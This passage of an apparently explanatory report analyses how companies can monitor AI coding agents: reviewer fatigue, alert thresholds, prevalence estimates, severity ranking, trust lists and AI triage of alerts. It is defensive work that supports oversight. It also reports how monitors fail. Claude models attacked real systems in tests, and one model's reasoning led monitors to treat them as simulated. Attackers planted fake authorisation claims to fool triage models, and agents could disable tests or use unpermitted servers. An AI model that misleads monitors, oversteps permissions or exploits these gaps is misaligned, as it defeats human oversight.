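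On one image-classification task, FALCON, which allows for the person's fatigue, had higher average accuracy than the best alternative. Its lead was 0.8 percentage points if the person stayed accurate, 3.8 points under normal fatigue and 5.0 points under rapid fatigue. Each method was trained for a specific fatigue pattern, and accuracy was averaged over every possible division of work between the person and the AI.

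The researchers also tested FALCON with a fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings, an average of 0.12 percentage points per reading. Turan's reviewer loses 2 points per review after reaching capacity.

If reviewers declined as slowly as the radiologists did, reviewing fewer actions would have no benefit in Turan's test. A reviewer who read all 125 actions would catch about 58 of the 83 dangerous ones. A reviewer who read only 80 (64%) would catch about the same number if the monitor left out every safe action, and fewer if it made any mistakes. Approving commands may be more tiring than reading mammograms, or people may take it less seriously, so a company needs to measure the decline among its own reviewers.

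Tired reviewers of agent alerts may also reject more harmless actions, an effect that Turan's model leaves out. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they judged correctly, fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how accuracy usually changes over a session, rather than assuming a particular fatigue curve, and adjusts to whether the person's recent answers were right. They tested it by replaying the real answers of three people who had each labelled 200 images. Compared with a system that ignored time, it raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

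A company could use the same approach for agent alerts only if it soon learned whether its reviewers' decisions were right. Planted test cases would provide some of this information. Mou and colleagues also warn that the system may not notice when a tired person has recovered if it rarely sends them cases, and that a company could misuse the accuracy records to monitor its staff. They have not tested their system with working clinicians or content moderators.

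### Whether to favour precision or recall

OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in Codex's automated code reviewer to make it more precise and keep developers' trust, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). The reviewer comments on bugs in proposed code changes, not on an agent's actions, but it raises the same question about false alarms.

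Their main argument is that people bypass a defence that is slow or noisy, however good it is technically. Many apparent bugs are false alarms or come from misunderstanding what the developer intended. Even a correct comment can waste time if it points out, for example, a typing error in someone's private research notebook. They want comments that maximise:

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

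The last term covers damage beyond the time spent checking, such as lost trust. If a correct comment saves *S* and a false alarm does extra damage *F*, a comment is worthwhile when its probability of being correct exceeds (*c* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*). With *S* = 50*c* and no extra damage, the cut-off is 2%, as before. If *F* = 5*c*, it rises to about 11%.

OpenAI's figures suggest developers find the comments useful. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud, and authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

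These results do not establish that higher precision kept developers' trust, because OpenAI does not report how developers responded to a noisier version. The 46% does not measure precision either, since developers can ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer merged pull requests now need later bug fixes, but they give no number, and they do not say how many serious bugs the reviewer misses because of its stricter setting.

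The case for accepting many false alarms is strongest when harm is rare and irreversible. Suppose a company would lose 1,000 hours of work if an agent deleted a production database, and a review takes ten minutes. One missed deletion would then waste as much time as 6,000 reviews take, so review by a perfect reviewer would save time if alert precision were above about 0.02%. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, the cut-off would still be only about 0.12%. Alerts about such deletions would therefore be well worth reading at a precision of 1.6%.

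*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports this side with a model of how many of an agent's actions people should review. If the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, the cheapest policy is to review everything. If the expected harm is a third of the cost, people should still review about a fifth of actions, because errors in unreviewed actions can spread to later ones. However, the model assumes that reviewers catch every problem and never tire.

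The two positions partly concern different kinds of harm. If a code reviewer misses a bug, tests or later fixes may deal with it, but they cannot recover a database whose backups are also gone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* accordingly reserves human review for actions such as high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar ones, and leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. It also recommends a maximum workload per reviewer for each level of risk.

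How much false alarms reduce *q* is still disputed, and no published study appears to have measured this effect for alerts about coding agents. A lower threshold might raise a monitor's recall from 60% to 90%, but if the extra alerts reduced *q* by more than a third, the company would stop fewer harmful actions overall. A company could measure the effect by changing the threshold for some of its reviewers and comparing how many planted cases each group caught.

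### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

The right threshold also depends on how a company uses the alerts. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks when training models to write code, but not when commenting on developers' work. A company that only wants to know how often its agents misbehave can also tolerate many false alarms, because nobody has to review every flag. Hall and Thompson consider current monitors extremely useful for this purpose, but not suitable for catching nearly every case.

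The company does have to correct the count with the formula introduced earlier, where *b* is the base rate, *r* the monitor's recall and *f* its false-positive rate:

*b* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The correction, now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from a paper on medical screening, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If a monitor flags 6.5% of sessions and has a 5% false-positive rate and 80% recall, the estimated share of sessions with misbehaviour is (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 2%. The uncorrected flag rate is more than three times as high.

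The table shows how far an error in *f* can move this estimate, with the flag rate kept at 6.5% and recall at 80%.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated share of harmful sessions |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.3% |
| 4.5% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 5.5% | 1.3% |
| 6% | 0.7% |
| 7% | −0.7% |

Errors in the assumed recall affect the estimate much less. With *f* at 5%, assuming a recall of 70% or 90% instead of 80% changes the estimate only to 2.3% or 1.8%.

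The negative figure in the last row is impossible, so at least one input is wrong or the sample was unlucky. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) report in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the correction often produces negative estimates in practice. They also criticise its usual form for treating a test's error rates as exact, when researchers have to estimate them from data.

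Uncertainty about the monitor's false-positive rate, *f*, can lead to a wide range of estimates for the share of harmful sessions. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 harmless sessions and find that the monitor flagged 50. The true false-positive rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 3.7% to 6.3%, so the estimated share of harmful sessions could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.7%. If the reviewers instead labelled 1,000 random sessions and ignored the monitor, they would estimate the share at about 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. When *f* is this high, the correction saves work only if the company can reuse one measurement of *f* for many estimates, such as weekly figures for several teams.

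Reusing *f* is risky because *f* can change with the agent and its work. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language models that grade other models' answers. One grader's value of *r* − *f* was 0.09 for one model's biology answers and 0.38 for another's. Reusing one model's error rates for another could make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. A company that replaced its agent but kept the old value of *f* could mistake a change in the monitor's accuracy for a change in the agent's behaviour.

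Fiedler also shows that errors in the inputs affect the result more as *r* − *f* gets smaller. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

The correction also fails when a monitor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check that flagged none of 100 test conversations with a food-ordering agent, although people found 23 distinct defects in them. The check reacted only to crashes and a few fixed conditions. A language model had noted many suspected faults in such conversations, but its notes had no effect on the result. When the flag rate is zero, the formula cannot give a positive estimate, however many defects exist.

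When misbehaviour is very rare, even a small false-positive rate can make an estimate of its frequency useless. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a language model to find pregnancies in police crash reports, where they appear in about one report in a thousand. Correcting the count across all reports would have required a near-zero false-positive rate, so the researchers applied the correction only to reports selected by an earlier search, about 78% of which were relevant. A company could similarly correct its count only for sessions involving deletions or credentials, but it would need a separate check for misbehaviour in other sessions.

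Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that Pinterest has run a system daily for over a year that uses a language model to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. When such content is rare, false positives distort the estimate more than misses do, so they adjust the model's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level.

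Pinterest keeps checking the error rates on samples drawn the same way as its daily samples. It applies the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the worked example, the false-positive rate is about three-quarters of the flag rate, so a company following Pinterest's rule would have to correct the flag rate.

Dobi and colleagues also sample risky content more heavily, then give those items less weight in the estimate to compensate. A company could likewise use its monitor's scores to choose which agent sessions people label. The labelled sample would contain more misbehaviour than a purely random one, and the estimate would still cover all sessions.

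## Reducing review work without making the monitor less sensitive

A company can save reviewers' time without raising the monitor's threshold by changing what happens before a person reviews an alert. The table lists five ways to do this. All of them can hide a real problem from reviewers, even one that the monitor would have caught or did catch.

| Method | Information it uses | Work it removes | What it may hide |
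|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by severity | The type of alert and the damage it could involve | Review of minor alerts | A serious problem filed under a minor type |
| Merging repeated alerts | Similarities between alerts | Repeated review of one cause | A real problem that resembles harmless ones |
| Trust settings | A list of the company's own repositories and services | Alerts about routine use of them | Misuse of a trusted destination |
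| Attaching evidence | Logs, commands and the user's request | Time spent looking things up | Facts that the summary leaves out |
| Closing alerts with another model | The alert and its context | Review of apparent false alarms | Real problems that the model dismisses |

### Ranking by severity

OpenAI ranks alerts about its own coding agents. Its monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes after it ends, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts staff, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

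Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* that ranking findings by severity reduced review work 43-fold. They ran an AI system 220 times on synthetic bundles of audit documents, such as invoices and bank statements. Eight automated checks produced 10,453 findings about these runs, which the researchers sorted into four severity levels adapted from a US military safety standard. The 243 findings in the top two levels went to people, and the other 10,210 went to automated tracking.

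A rule set each check's severity in advance, so the system did not assess how serious each finding was. Of the 243 findings sent to people, 220 came from a check for missing documents. The test software had counted hidden macOS files as documents, so this check raised the same false alarm in every run. Without this check, people would have received 23 findings and the reduction would have been 445-fold.

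Most of the findings withheld from human reviewers reflected a real fault. One check produced 10,057 of them because the system was reading every document as an invoice. The rules rated these findings as marginal, even though the fault was one reason the system missed accounting errors that the researchers had planted in 100 bundles. The checks also produced the same pattern of findings with and without the planted errors. The 43-fold cut therefore does not show that the withheld findings were safe to discard, or that the remaining 243 included the most important ones.

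The system processed audit documents, not code, but rules for coding agents could fail in the same way. If a company rated every edit to a test as minor, reviewers would never see an agent switch off the test that protects the company's payment system. Severity ratings should therefore depend on what the agent changed as well as the type of action.

### Merging alerts with one cause

In that experiment, merging the findings about the invoice fault into one item and those about the hidden-file error into another would have further reduced the number of items for people to review, from 243 to 178, counting every type of finding.

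*AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system that groups alerts from cloud services by attributes such as the rule that raised them. A language model proposes a common rule to replace several overlapping ones. The system then tests the new rule on past alerts and sends it back for revision if it would miss a critical one. This check protects against missing the kinds of critical alert that have already occurred, but not new kinds.

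Deciding which alerts belong together is hard. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of public reports of AI misbehaviour, researchers had to remove duplicates from 895 reports. They grouped posts with similar wording, then combined groups about the same product and action within 60 days if the texts were similar enough, and checked 14 widely shared incidents individually. They acknowledge that the method could leave duplicates or merge separate incidents. These errors partly cancel out in a count, but in a review queue a wrong merge can mean that nobody looks at a real incident, while a duplicate wastes a few minutes.

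Suppose 200 alerts concern agents deleting a folder named `build`, and in one of them the folder holds the only copy of a release. A reviewer who opens five of the 200 at random has a 2.5% chance of seeing that alert. Grouping alerts by command, project and whether a backup exists would separate it from the others.

### Telling the monitor what to trust

A trust setting prevents false alarms by giving the monitor information it lacks about the company's infrastructure. In auto mode, the setting is a list named `autoMode.environment`. Its entries are in ordinary language, and Anthropic advises users to write them as if describing the infrastructure to a new engineer. An entry could read "Source control: github.com/example-corp and all repositories under it." Others can name internal web domains, cloud storage and package registries.

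The classifier uses the list to determine what is outside the company, so the entries mainly prevent false alarms about data leaving the company. Anthropic suggests starting with the company's source-control organisation and its most important internal services, then adding domains and storage.

Trusting a destination does not allow the agent to send every kind of data there. For example, the classifier can accept confidential material going to a private repository, but passwords and personal data do not become acceptable there just because the repository is private. Anthropic recommends a trust entry for a destination that the agent needs throughout a task, and an allow rule for a command that the user never wants reviewed. For a single action, the user can say in a message that they intend it and let the agent retry.

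Administrators can set entries for the whole organisation, and developers can add to these but not remove them. However, a developer's exception can override the organisation's soft blocking rules, so administrators need a separate deny rule for anything that must never run. Claude Code ignores trust lists in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise add rules that allow its own actions.

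Someone who understands both the infrastructure and the settings needs to maintain these lists. Leaving the entry `"$defaults"` out of a customised list of soft blocking rules removes every built-in soft blocking rule, including those against force-pushing and deploying to production. If a company gives up a web domain and someone else registers it, an old trust entry could make uploads to the new owner look routine.

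Claude Code can draft trust entries from the project's files and from the servers and storage named in recent commands. This saves typing, but someone has to check the draft because an agent may have used one of those servers without permission.

### Attaching evidence to each alert

Gathering evidence for the reviewer can shorten a review without removing any alerts. *Agentic Observability* (2026) gives an example from Adobe's online shop, where an engineer needed 8 to 13 minutes to investigate a formatting error by searching the logs, identifying the affected version of the page and running a checking script. A group of AI agents did this in 70 to 105 seconds and posted a summary, leaving the engineer to correct and republish the page.

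The saving could be smaller for coding-agent alerts, because a script can find a formatting error but cannot determine what a user meant to allow.

A summary can also mislead the reviewer if it relies on the agent's own reasoning. Anthropic tested new offline monitors on the incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The monitors missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. An alert should therefore include the exact command, its target and the user's own words, with links to the transcript.

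Evidence that a model cites may be genuine but irrelevant. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), language models reviewed security alerts in a simulated company network. Every event they cited was in the evidence, but in real attacks only 56% to 68% of the cited events belonged to the attack.

### Letting another model close alerts

Auto mode's careful check already clears many of the fast check's false alarms. For alerts that would otherwise go to human reviewers, the closest evidence comes from security operations and static analysis.

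In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) divided the investigation of security alerts among several agents. One chose which investigations an alert needed, others gathered evidence from logs and user records, and another reached a verdict. If any investigation found a reason for action, the alert went to a person. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools.

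That improvement is hard to interpret because they calculated the rate from alerts that the system judged to need no action. Read literally, the rate is the share of those alerts that were real, not the share of harmless alerts that reached people. They report no separate recall figure, and the system's F1 of 0.78 on alerts that needed action is compatible with a recall anywhere from 64% to 100%. The system took 152 seconds and 23,600 tokens per alert, compared with 45 seconds and about 4,200 tokens for the single agent.

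*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) directly measured how often agents dismissed real vulnerabilities when checking static-analysis warnings. The agents could search the code before deciding whether each warning was real. The main test used small Java programs, about half of them deliberately vulnerable. Between them, four analysis tools had flagged 98.3% of the safe programs, and the best agent reduced this to 6.3%. But it dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities. The table compares this result with smaller tests on real projects, using percentages calculated from the published results.

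| Warnings | Agent and model | False alarms closed | Real problems wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java test programs | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 22% |
| Real Java projects | OpenHands, GPT-5 | 93% | 67% |
| Real Java projects | OpenHands, DeepSeek Chat | 39% | 0% (none of 19) |
| Recent C and C++ projects | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 4% (1 of 28) |

The share of false alarms closed is similar in three of the four rows, while the share of real problems wrongly closed ranges from 4% to 67%. Results also depended on the type of problem. In the main test, the agent dismissed about 1% of database injection flaws, which it could find by following data through the code, but 84.5% of weak hashing flaws (scrambling data with an outdated method). Xiong and Zhang suggest that it may have treated some of the hashing warnings as advice about good practice. A model reviewing agent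 alerts could make a similar mistake when an agent breaks company policy without causing visible damage.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The average cost in Xiong and Zhang's study ranged from $0.003 to $0.19 per warning, depending on the agent and model. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that manual inspection at Tencent takes 10 to 20 minutes per warning. It also reports that combining language models with conventional program analysis removed 94% to 98% of Tencent's false alarms while keeping recall high.

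Suppose a model with the error rates in the table's first row reviewed the 1,300 daily alerts in the staffing example. It would leave 63 of the 980 false alarms and 249 of the 320 correct alerts in the queue. Review time would fall from 217 hours to 52, but the model would wrongly close alerts on 71 harmful sessions. Overall recall would fall from 80% to 62%, even though the monitor itself had not changed. The company should check whether raising the monitor's threshold until its recall is also 62% would leave fewer than 63 false alarms, in which case the second model would not help.

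### Limiting what the model may close

Canale found a similar loss in the simulated network. The models closed about 90% of the false alarms for less than one cent per alert, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks.

Canale then added fixed rules. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to people, and the model could close the others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. The system also improved the alerts by combining signals from related accounts and machines. In three simulations, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached people regardless of the model's output, and the model dismissed none of the other 25. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, the model dismissed four attacks.

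In the first three simulations, the model still closed 109 alerts that contained traces of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Merging an attack's alerts before the model reviews them could remove this protection, because one wrong decision would close them all.

Simulated attackers also learned to write plausible excuses into fields they controlled, such as a claim that a debugging tool was authorised for an urgent repair. A coding agent could mislead a triage model in the same way by claiming to have permission, so auto mode hides the agent's messages from its classifier.

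Training can also make a model too willing to close alerts. In one experiment, the main part of Canale's reward gave a model +1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, +0.5 for sending an attack to a person, and nothing for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it to a person earns 0.5*p*, so closing earns more whenever *p* is below 40%. In the earlier example, where a miss was 50 times as bad as a review, every case above 2% should have gone to a person, assuming that reviewer made no mistakes.

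After each of six training runs, some with a modified reward, the model wrongly closed more alerts about unfamiliar types of attack than before. Canale could not establish that the reward caused this.

In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) instead used the model only if it caught every known threat. Their method rewrites the model's instructions using 100 past alerts and accepts only versions that miss none of the threats among them. If no version passes, people review every alert. The researchers tested the method on real alerts from a large company's security centre, treating the analysts' decisions as correct. On 150 later alerts in each of four categories, the model missed no threats in three categories but about 12 of 60 in the fourth. One of those three categories contained only five threats, so its result is weak evidence.

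### Checking a sample of what nobody reviewed

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a closed security alert may get no further review, so a wrongly dismissed attack can continue unnoticed. Reviewers see the false alarms a model leaves open, but not the real problems it closes. A company can measure how many real problems the model closes only by having people check a random sample of closed alerts. Chen and colleagues include this check in their design, and they revise the model's instructions after a single missed threat.

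Suppose reviewers check 300 closed alerts and find that none is real. If a share *p* of all closed alerts is real, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. For any sample of *n* alerts with no real problems, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how many real alerts there are. If a model closes 950 alerts a day and 1% of them are real, it dismisses nine or ten real problems. In the staffing example with a 2% base rate, the monitor catches 320 harmful sessions a day, so the model would dismiss about 3% of them. At a 0.1% base rate, the monitor catches only 16, so the model could dismiss more than half.

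Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 closed alerts with no real problems among them, or 500 hours of review at ten minutes per alert. A company could spread the review over several weeks if the model, its instructions and the agents' work stayed much the same.

A much smaller sample can expose a bad triage model. In the example where the model wrongly closed 71 real alerts, those were about 7% of the 988 alerts it closed. Checking 40 of the closed alerts at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one real alert.

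These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every real problem in the sample. If they recognise only half, 300 apparently clean alerts are compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Reviewers should therefore have enough time for each sampled alert and should not see the model's verdict first. Alerts held back by severity rules or closed as part of a merged group need their own samples because their error rates may differ.

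Sampling closed alerts cannot reveal harmful sessions that the monitor failed to flag. In the staffing example with a 2% base rate, about 0.4% of unflagged sessions are harmful, so a random sample of 300 unflagged sessions would contain no harmful ones 28% of the time. The company can sample riskier sessions more heavily, as Pinterest does with risky content, but it also has to include sessions that never reached the monitor.
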